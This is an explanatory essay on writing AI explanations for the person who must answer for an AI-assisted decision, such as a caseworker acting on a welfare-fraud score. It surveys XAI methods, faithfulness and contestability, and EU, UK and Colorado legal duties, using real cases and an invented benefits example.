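# Designing AI explanations for the person who must answer for the decision

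## What is an AI explanation, and who has to answer for the decision?

An AI explanation is an account of how or why an AI system produced a particular output from a particular input. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for producing such accounts. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had an explanation component. Explaining outputs became harder when developers turned to machine learning models, such as deep neural networks, whose internal calculations no person can follow.

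AI systems now advise people on welfare claims, bail, loans and medical treatment. A person usually still makes the decision, and someone has to justify it afterwards. Whoever has to justify it may need a different explanation than the developer who repairs the model or the applicant whose claim has failed does.

### The people around the model

In mid-2023 the city of Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, and any application with a score above 0.56 went forward, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists. Three employees then handled the application in turn. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch government database, sets out the steps: an enforcement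 officer checked whether the application really merited investigation, another investigated it and gave an opinion, and an employee of the income support department took the decision. The employee who decided thus had a colleague's advice to go on, two steps away from the model's label. (The city shelved the tool that November. Investigations had gone up, the chance of finding a faulty application had barely changed, and new biases had appeared.)

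A model like this involves four kinds of people. The *operator* works directly with the system and reads its output first. The *accountable decision-maker* has to justify the decision to others and may bear its consequences, whether or not they use the tool themselves. The *affected person* is the claimant, suspect, defendant or patient the decision is about. A *reviewer*, such as a supervisor, tribunal, appeal court or auditor, examines the decision afterwards.

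One person can fill several of these roles. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar list to six scenarios, and also includes the system's creators and the people whose data trained it. A driver with a route-planning app operates it, decides on the route and is affected by the result. A judge who consults a risk tool before granting bail may be both operator and decision-maker. In a bank, the employee at the counter runs the tool, but more senior staff have set the rule that turns its output into a loan or a refusal. The research team disagreed about the medical scenario, in which the doctor chooses treatment options on the system's advice and answers to the medical regulator, but the patient makes the final decision.

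Suppose a benefits office runs a fraud model over its claims. The model scores one claim 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the office sends every claim above 0.70 to a caseworker. The file contains two cash deposits in May, and the address register lists a second adult in the claimant's home. The caseworker must decide whether to suspend payment, and if she suspends it, she signs the letter. She is both the operator and the accountable decision-maker. The claimant is the affected person, and a tribunal that hears his appeal is the reviewer.

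The case is invented, but single scores like this one are real. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* documents how Rotterdam reduced hundreds of details about each welfare recipient to one fraud risk score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions describes a more limited use. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), it is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, and staff make all decisions. A month earlier, Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), denied that it uses AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

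### Answering for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European governance, defines accountability more narrowly than the word of praise it often is in everyday use. It describes a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from merely supplying information. The consequence may be a formal penalty, but it may also be a blocked or amended decision or damage to the actor's reputation. An office that published the source code of its fraud model would be more transparent, but publishing it would not by itself make anyone accountable for using the model.

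The caseworker answers to more than one forum. Her manager, a tribunal and an auditor apply different standards and want different information, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums also face the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Developers chose the model's inputs, a manager set the cut-off at 0.70, a clerk entered the address, and the caseworker signed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning and argues that a person harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs to the forum and may demand an explanation.

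The person who signs the letter may not be the one who must answer for it in public. Bovens observes that in most public organisations, the highest official answers to the outside world while staff answer to their superiors. The caseworker may never appear before the tribunal but still have to give her manager reasons that the tribunal would accept.

The person who operates an AI tool does not always make the decision. In the finance workplaces that *From Tool to Agent* (2026) covers, the AI system made the consequential decision, and employees who had no power to decide had to explain it to customers. A human reviewer may also have little information to work with. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, a civil servant had to review by hand each person whom the system marked as a fraud risk, but received no information about why the score was high (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare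 benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021).

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes that whoever authorises an action must have access to the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. It does not require that person to reconstruct every operation of the model, which would be unfeasible and might not even be informative. This seems right, and it means that the civil servant would have needed enough information to be able to refuse.

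The caseworker also needs to distinguish two kinds of "why". Martens and colleagues contrast "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy". An answer to the first question lists the causes of the system's output. A *justification* gives the reasons that make a decision right under a law or professional standard. If the rules allow suspension where there is evidence of undeclared income, the caseworker has to point to that evidence, and a score of 0.82 does not count as such evidence.

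### Kinds of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) surveys the main techniques, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers those for language models. Five kinds of explanation matter most here. For each, the right-hand column gives a made-up example of what the caseworker might read beside the 0.82.

| Kind | How it is produced | In the benefits case |
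|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Software estimates how much each input contributed to the output, for instance by altering inputs and recording how the output moves | "Cash deposits: large effect. Second adult at address: medium effect." |
| Counterfactual explanation | An algorithm searches for a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output | "With one adult at the address, the score would have been below 0.70." |
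| Similar cases | Software retrieves the past cases closest to this one, by some chosen measure of similarity | "Seven of the ten most similar claims involved undeclared income." |
| Readable rules | Developers build the model from rules or a small decision tree, or train a simple model of that type to imitate an opaque one | "Cash deposits and a second adult: high risk." |
| Self-explanation | A language model writes out its reasons, before or after its answer | "The deposits look like wages that the claimant has not declared." |

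LIME and SHAP are two common attribution methods. LIME creates slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights serve as the explanation. SHAP divides the credit for the output among the inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory. Both methods, like most counterfactual methods, work on a finished model from outside, and Liao and Varshney warn that most such after-the-fact techniques involve some approximation. Amsterdam avoided part of the problem by choosing an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model designed to be readable.

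A self-explanation is possible only when the language model itself gave the answer. If a separate fraud model produced a score of 0.82 and a chatbot then writes a paragraph about it, that paragraph is not a self-explanation, because the chatbot has no special access to the fraud model's calculation.

All five kinds describe the model, but none covers the manager's choice of 0.70 as the cut-off, which did as much as the model to send this claim to the caseworker. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a Dutch city's welfare-fraud model, criticizes XAI research in general for rarely accounting for the social and institutional system around a model.

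### Faithfulness, contestability and actionability

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes the factors that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*, the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. Faithfulness is also hard to measure.

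A decision is *contestable* if somebody can find grounds to challenge it and have the challenge considered. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) focuses on the grounds and calls for enough information for the affected person to demand that the decision be revoked. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: evidence that the data about the person may be wrong, that the model may have ignored evidence that outweighs the rest, or that other models with equally good support may disagree about the case. Grounds alone are not enough. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists further points at which a challenge can fail, including the lack of a forum, of standards for judging the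 appeal, or of any correction after a successful appeal.

*Actionability* is the degree to which an explanation helps its reader choose a useful next step. Much of the technical literature focuses on *recourse*, meaning what the affected person could change about themselves to get a favorable decision next time. Freiesleben and colleagues note that recourse assumes the decision is valid, whereas people challenge a decision because they suspect it is wrong. Professionals have a much wider range of next steps. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined cases and collected 60 actions, which drew on 12 categories of information. Some actions were clicks on the screen, some were phone calls to a pharmacist, and some were only changes of mind, such as trusting the system more. Fourteen interviews are too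 few to establish how common each action is, but the variety suggests that "useful to the user" is far too vague a design goal.

An explanation can have any one of these qualities and lack the others.

An explanation can be faithful to the model but too vague to act on. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that an attribution chart for a Danish benefits-fraud model gives heavy weight to inputs with names like "housing score". Even if the chart is accurate, a claimant cannot dispute a "housing score" without knowing what went into it, and a caseworker cannot tell which document to ask for.

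*Good only for a challenge.* Suppose the caseworker's letter gives a stay abroad in May as the reason for suspension, although the model used no travel data. The claimant can prove that he was at home and demand his money. But the reason is false as an account of the model, and it sends the caseworker to the wrong evidence: whatever his passport shows, the score remains 0.82 and nobody has looked into the deposits. (For the claimant, of course, an appeal is itself a useful step. The two qualities come apart most clearly when the caseworker is the reader.)

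Some explanations are only actionable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because they would trust the answers with highlighted words and doubt those with highlighted punctuation. But the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning, and a person affected by the decision could not use them to contest it.

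### Four sets of questions about one score

Liao and Varshney report an "XAI Question Bank" of more than 50 questions that users ask of AI systems, from "why this prediction?" to "how well does it perform?". It is based on interviews with 20 designers, so it records users' questions as designers reported them. Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, found similar variety at a company building a tool to assess COVID-19 patients from lung X-rays. Developers, medical experts, decision-makers and the wider audience all had different concerns. This study also relied on the people building the tool, and interviewed no clinicians or patients.

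The data scientist would ask whether a score of 0.82 means an 82 per cent chance of fraud. It may not if fraud is more common in the training data than among live claims. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. Suppose that half of the invented model's training cases were fraudulent, against 7 in 100 live claims, and that its scores were accurate probabilities for the training cases. A score of 0.82 then means odds of 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1, in the training data. Multiplying by 7/93 corrects for the rarity of fraud among live claims and lowers the odds to about 0.34 to 1, a probability of roughly 26 per cent.

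The caseworker would want that figure too, because a one-in-four suspicion calls for a different letter than a four-in-five suspicion. She would also want to know which facts in this claim's file drove the score and whether they are correct. Then she would need to know what she could ask for to settle the matter, whether payment should continue in the meantime, and, if she suspends it, which reasons she can give under her own name.

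The claimant would ask what the office holds against him and how soon the money will come back. In Stewart's example, a person told "your risk score was 0.73" can neither verify the number nor produce evidence against it. A score of 0.82 would be no more useful to the claimant. But if the second adult moved out in February and the register is out of date, he can send proof once he learns that the entry counted against him.

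The tribunal would ask more about what the caseworker did than about what the model did. It would ask how she interpreted the deposits, whether she gave the claimant a chance to explain them, and whether she would have signed the same letter if the file had come without a score.

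## What does the law require the responsible person to know and to explain?

How well the caseworker could answer the tribunal depends partly on what the law required her office to tell her. Two legal duties matter here, and people often confuse them. An organisation may have to explain a decision to the person it affects. The organisation, or the company that supplied the AI system, may also have to help the person who decides understand the system's output well enough to overrule it. An office can send the claimant a clear letter, drafted by its lawyers, while the caseworker who signs it has seen only the system's output, 0.82.

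For the most part, different rules create the two duties. The table covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the European Union's data protection law; the EU's AI Act; British law; and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an American state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. (Rules of evidence, which govern what a court may accept from a machine, are a separate matter.)

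| Law | What the affected person can demand | What the human who decides must have |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Article 15(1)(h): an explanation of an automated decision | No list of requirements, but a decision without real human involvement counts as automated |
| AI Act | Article 86: an explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements | Articles 13, 14 and 26: instructions, training and the authority to disregard the output |
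| British law | Article 22C of the UK GDPR: information about an automated decision and a chance to contest it | The *Tameside* duty, for public bodies: enough relevant information to decide properly |
| Colorado | A plain-language disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Specified information, but only for the person who reconsiders the decision on request |

### The explanation owed to the affected person

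Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this amounts to a right to an explanation, settling a question lawyers had argued over for years.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the company supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The information CK did receive showed that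 she had a very good credit standing, even though the assessment behind the refusal had gone against her.

The court held that CK may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The company must explain how it arrived at the result that counted against her, and a sensible account of some other calculation is not enough.

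The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. An expert in the Vienna proceedings wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step counts as an explanation. The affected person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision, however complex the system is.

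The judgment suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A claimant told that the score would have been below 0.70 with one adult at the address would see at once what to dispute. But a counterfactual covers only the inputs it changes, so this claimant would learn nothing about the cash deposits, which affected the score more.

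Searches for counterfactuals can also be unstable, so two similar claimants could receive different explanations. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. DiCE, a well-known program that searches for counterfactuals, scored 5 for naming only inputs that influence the output, but 1 for stability, partly because its search starts at random. SHAP scored 4 for stability and LIME 1. These ratings are judgements drawn from the literature. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers then changed all of them. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring any one of them. An organisation that holds the model can avoid the random search by rerunning the case with a change that matters to the claimant.

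Companies can no longer cite trade secrets to refuse access outright. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the affected person may see. The EU Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court may therefore see more than the affected person does. This does not help the employee who acted on the score, who may never have seen the formula behind it.

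### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and the right that CK won applies only to those decisions. A caseworker's signature on the suspension letter would seem to exclude it from both.

The same court had already narrowed that way out in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The judges also saw that otherwise nobody would have to explain anything,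 because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

The judgment gives no percentage. If the benefits office suspends payment in 97 of every 100 claims that score above 0.70, the score looks like the decision, whoever signs it. If the caseworker and her colleagues suspend 30 in 100, after reading the files and speaking to the claimants, the decision is probably theirs, and the claimant can no longer count on Article 15(1)(h). Awkwardly, the claimant's right under the GDPR to learn how the model worked gets weaker as the caseworker takes her job more seriously.

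### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, whether or not a human takes part in the decision. The list includes credit scoring and the assessment of eligibility for public benefits. On request, the organisation must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Sovrano and colleagues connect this requirement to the person's ability to contest the outcome.

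Under Article 86, the caseworker's letter would have to cover more than a counterfactual does. It would have to explain the system's role, including that the claim reached her because it scored above 0.70. It would also have to explain the main elements of the decision, which are presumably her grounds for suspending payment, namely the deposits and the second adult. Explaining those elements comes close to justifying the decision, and no explanation method can do it, because it concerns her reasoning and not the model.

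It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the rules for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards were late. The briefing's timeline gives no separate date for Article 86, which is in the chapter on market surveillance, not the one on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But Article 86 gives a right only in respect of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. An organisation that receives a request this winter will probably reply that the right cannot apply until those rules do, in December 2027. That argument has some merit, but it would leave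 a provision that is formally in effect unused for sixteen months, and a court might prefer to give it some use.

### What the AI Act provides for the human who decides

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. (Article 11 also requires detailed technical documentation, but this is mainly for regulators.) For Annex III systems, these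 duties also begin in December 2027.

None of these articles explicitly requires that the caseworker receive an explanation of each score. The instructions must describe any features the system has for explaining its output, but this duty does not require the system to have any. A supplier might therefore argue that a manual and a training day are enough. But a caseworker who cannot tell which facts raised a score to 0.82 can hardly interpret it and has little basis for reversing it. Reading the articles to require an explanation of each score fits the purpose of Article 14 better, though it leaves open how detailed the explanation must be.

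The Act also refers to overseers rather than to the person who answers for the decision, who may be someone else. In Amsterdam's welfare trial, the enforcement officer who checked the model's flags was not the employee who made the decision. A city that trained only the enforcement officer could claim to have a competent overseer, but the employee who made the decision would still have had to rely on whatever information about the model, if any, a colleague's advice included.

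### Human involvement that counts

The GDPR does not list what a decision-maker must know, but companies can be fined heavily for leaving humans out of decisions. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently when low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. Complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022 led to the investigation, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

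The authority found that no human took part in the decisions and that drivers did not receive enough information about the automated process. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed against the fine, so the courts may still disagree with the authority.

Because the authority treated the decisions as fully automated, the case does not settle how much human involvement would have been enough. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token involvement is not enough. The person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a similar test in California's new regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. The human must understand the output, consider it with any other relevant information, and have the power to decide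 differently as a result.

A business that passes California's test is exempt from the state's rules on automated decisions, because its technology no longer counts as replacing human judgement. Employers therefore have a reason to train the person who reads the output and give that person real power, but they have an equally good reason to claim falsely that they have done so. A regulator could ask for the caseworker's record of overruling the model, which would be harder to fake than a training certificate.

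### What the signing official knew

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22C of the UK GDPR, an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must give the affected person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved. Article 22C does not specify what the human who intervenes has to understand. The European judgments on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet do not bind British courts, but judges may consider them.

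An older rule requires decision-makers in public bodies to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Lawyers call it the *Tameside* duty of inquiry, after a 1976 case. The education secretary had ordered Tameside, a council near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected majority had dropped. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the council. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it.

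The duty falls on the person who decides, and knowledge held by others in the organisation may not satisfy it. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a minister as knowing whatever the civil servants knew. In the invented benefits office, the data scientist knows that a score of 0.82 may mean only about a 26 per cent probability of fraud. If the court's reasoning extends to caseworkers, the data scientist's knowledge does not count as the caseworker's, so somebody has to tell her.

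However, the duty is not demanding. Courts largely let the public body decide how far to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The duty also does not necessarily require the caseworker to understand the model. If she sets the score aside, asks the claimant about the deposits and checks who lives at the address, she may well know everything relevant to the suspension. She needs to know how reliable the score is and what went into it only to the extent that she lets it influence her.

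### Colorado's more detailed list

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, "meaningful human review" requires a trained person with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input data, and the principal factors that produced the output. The developer does not have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose.

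The list is good, but it covers only the review that an affected person can request after an adverse outcome, and the organisation must provide that review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The list does not apply to the employee who made the original decision, so an insurer could give its first-line staff a score with no explanation and keep one well-informed colleague for customers who complain.

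Within 30 days, the affected person also receives a plain-language disclosure about the decision and the technology's role in it. People may have false data about themselves corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. In the benefits case, the claimant could have the entry about the second adult corrected but could not demand a change to the 0.82.

The law might not cover the hypothetical fraud model at all. The Colorado General Assembly included public benefits but excluded activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and it is debatable whether suspending someone's payment counts as such an activity. The law's main provisions also don't cover most health-care providers and regulated medical devices. Federal law has its own test for clinical software, which depends on whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Only Colorado's Attorney General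 can enforce the state law's disclosure and review rights.

The details depend on rules that the state has to adopt before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Under the draft of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organisation would break the law if it could not explain how the technology had influenced a decision or could not accurately give the principal reasons. If a risk score was among the reasons, the organisation would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 for likely property damage.

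The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and business groups want further changes. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions still go beyond the statute. Crenshaw also complains that businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they take effect, and that their only reassurance is a statement that the Attorney General will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The strict August wording may therefore not make it into the final rules, or may go largely unenforced at first.

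Another criticism is that the August draft requires too little detail. Under the draft, it would be specific enough to say that a refusal rested on the applicant's "credit score and length of employment". In comments filed in October and summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill objects that naming a category of data does not tell people what to investigate. An applicant who learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a required twelve can question the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. Thornhill also asks that organisations separate the factors behind a system's output from their own reasons for acting on it. That would help the caseworker as much as the claimant, because her office would have to decide, before she signs, why a score of 0.82 should lead to a suspension rather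 than a phone call.

### A duty to explain without the evidence

The organisation that must explain a decision often lacks what it needs to do so. In the SCHUFA case, the court dealt with one form of this problem by placing the duty on the company that calculated the score. That works when a single supplier produces a single number. Piernot's November 2026 analysis, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes longer chains, in which the user of a system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the maker of the underlying model each hold part of the record. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but they often fail to log the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result.

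Colorado's lawmakers recognised part of this difficulty. An organisation has to pass on details such as the sources of the data only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. The August draft would nevertheless have treated an inability to explain the decision as a violation. It asks less of developers, saying that they "should" provide instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the main factors behind an output, and it lets them withhold trade secrets. An organisation would therefore be wise to settle in the purchase contract what the developer must provide. In Europe the supplier's duties under Article 13 do not begin until December 2027, so a contract may be the only protection until then.

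The gap widens over time. Suppose that the benefits office scores the claim in June, the supplier updates the model in August, and the tribunal hears the appeal the following January. The office's log shows the inputs and the score of 0.82. The tribunal asks whether the outdated address entry made the difference, which is the sort of question that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested an explanation could answer. To find out, somebody would have to run the claim again with one adult at the address, but the model that produced the 0.82 no longer exists. Running the updated model would only show how the entry affects that model's score.

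The record-keeping rules do not reliably prevent this. Colorado requires organisations to keep for three years the records needed to show compliance, which "may" include version identifiers. The AI Act requires organisations using a system to keep the logs they hold for at least six months, a period that would have ended in December in this example. Unless the office kept the old version or tested the effect of the address entry in June, nobody can tell the tribunal why the model scored the claim at 0.82, although the caseworker can still explain what she found in the file.

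## Should an explanation be written for the accountable person rather than for the operator or the person affected?

The claimant, the caseworker and the tribunal would each use an explanation of why the model scored the claim at 0.82 for a different purpose. The law gives rights to some of them and duties to others, but it largely does not specify whose needs the explanation should meet.

In the invented office, the caseworker both operates the tool and signs the letter, so the example doesn't show how the needs of those two roles differ. Suppose the office splits her job, much as Amsterdam did, so that a clerk reads the scores and passes on the claims worth pursuing, and the caseworker decides from his note. The clerk only has to choose which files to open, so a coloured bar beside each input may be all he needs. The caseworker needs reasons she can give the claimant in a letter and defend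 to her manager, which a coloured bar doesn't provide, and she may never open the tool at all. If developers design the explanation only for the operator, she has to rely on what the clerk includes in his note.

### Reasons that someone has to pass on

*From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 study of workplace roles, offers direct evidence about people in this position. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each: six doctors, five bankers and loan officers, and five people in jobs ranging from crew member at a multinational chain to recruiting director. AI assisted the doctors, who made the final decisions. It approved or refused the bank's loans, and the employees told the customers the result. In the third group, it allocated shifts and resources or produced recommendations that colleagues expected everyone to follow.

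The doctors wanted help checking the output against their own judgement. One radiologist wanted a warning when the thickness or angle of the scan's slices made the software less reliable. Experienced doctors preferred a brief signal and less experienced ones needed fuller reasoning, but the tools gave everyone the same explanation. The crew members instead wanted to know why the scheduling software kept assigning the same colleague to the same station, which an explanation of a single shift could not show.

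The bank employees needed explanations they could give to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker explained. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, one approved and the other refused, and said he could only apologize to them. These employees wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer could change. In a design exercise during the same sessions, they sketched explanations for the customer to read. The study calls such an employee an "explainer-of-record" and recommends "relay-capable" explanations, which an employee can use in a conversation with someone else.

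This supports tailoring, but only indirectly, since the explanation that best served the accountable employee was one a customer could understand. The evidence is also thin. Each position of the AI system corresponded mostly to one line of work, so the bankers' needs may come from banking as much as from their lack of authority. The researchers interviewed no customers, so nobody knows whether customers would have been satisfied with the explanations the bankers wanted.

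### The reader's task and the reader's role

A job title may be a poor guide to what someone needs from an explanation. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to earlier schemes that sort readers into roles or rank them from novice to expert, and instead describe what people know separately from what they are trying to do. That knowledge may be formal theory, practical skill or personal experience, and it may concern machine learning, the subject matter or the wider social setting. The caseworker might know nothing about machine learning but have a thorough knowledge of benefits law, and know from experience that many people in her town do seasonal work for cash.

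Suresh and colleagues list seven objectives, which include improving a model, justifying an action that its output influenced, and contesting a decision. People in different roles can share an objective. For example, lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the affected person does. A single task can also serve several objectives. Someone who discovers that a model discriminates can use this to challenge a decision or to decide how far to rely on the model. The researchers built the framework from the literature and their own discussions and tried it out on 58 papers. Designers can therefore use it to describe needs, but not to estimate how common each need is.

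If they are right, designers should write explanations for the act of justifying a decision, which is slightly different from writing for the accountable person. The caseworker justifies the decision in her letter, her manager does so in an audit, and the office's lawyer does so at the tribunal. The caseworker and the claimant both need to discover that the address entry is out of date, but they need different wording. The caseworker understands "Household composition: 2 adults", while the claimant needs to read that the office thinks his brother still lives with him.

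### Telling the decision-maker about liability

In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) ask for content that would matter mainly to the decision-maker. They see doctors and similar professionals as buffers between AI systems and more vulnerable people, a role that requires them to understand their own legal liability and have grounds for resisting a bad recommendation. "Legally informative" content states the law, for instance that doctors are fully liable for harm from decisions they make with a hospital's own in-house system. "Legally actionable" content may later serve as evidence, as a doctor's notes do in a malpractice case, though it is not itself about law.

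Grounds for refusing seem useful. If the caseworker reads that nobody has confirmed the address entry since January, she can hold back the letter, which also benefits the claimant. Reminders of liability are riskier. The same paper reports that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to order more tests, refer more patients elsewhere and restrict what they treat, which raises costs without seeming to improve care. An explanation that reminded doctors of their liability might encourage more of this. In the benefits office, the effect would depend on what staff are blamed for. If auditors look for fraud that staff missed and nobody counts wrongful suspensions, a nervous caseworker will suspend benefits. These effects are guesses, because the paper argues a position and doesn't test any designs.

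Mansi and colleagues also give a reason to worry about their own proposal. Companies have a commercial incentive to make explanations useful to decision-makers, but little incentive to make them useful to the people affected. Those people may then receive explanations that omit anything they could use against the decision-maker.

### The case for putting the affected person first

The claimant has the strongest motive to find an error in the score, because he loses his rent money if it is wrong, while the caseworker loses perhaps an hour correcting the file. The claimant often has the best information too, because he knows when his brother moved out and where the cash came from.

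Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people affected by a decision need more than a description of the model. People tend to see a decision system as acting on the purposes of the institution that uses it, so they ask whether the outcome is right as well as how the system produced it. A list of input weights answers only the second question. The paper calls for justifications, meaning accounts of the norms and values behind a system's use, which are broader than the legal reasons for one decision. It claims that justifications meet affected people's need for information, help them decide whether and where to contest a decision, and make everyone involved in building and running the system think about how they would defend it.

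The paper's example is a system that Austria's employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. After a legal challenge in 2020, the system never went into operation as planned. One sample sheet gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm a jobseeker. Another lists the ethical principles that the service said had guided the system. In the benefits case, a similar sheet might explain why the office counts household members at all and what it does to limit false alarms. If the office claims to confirm every address before it acts but did not confirm this one, the claimant has grounds for appeal.

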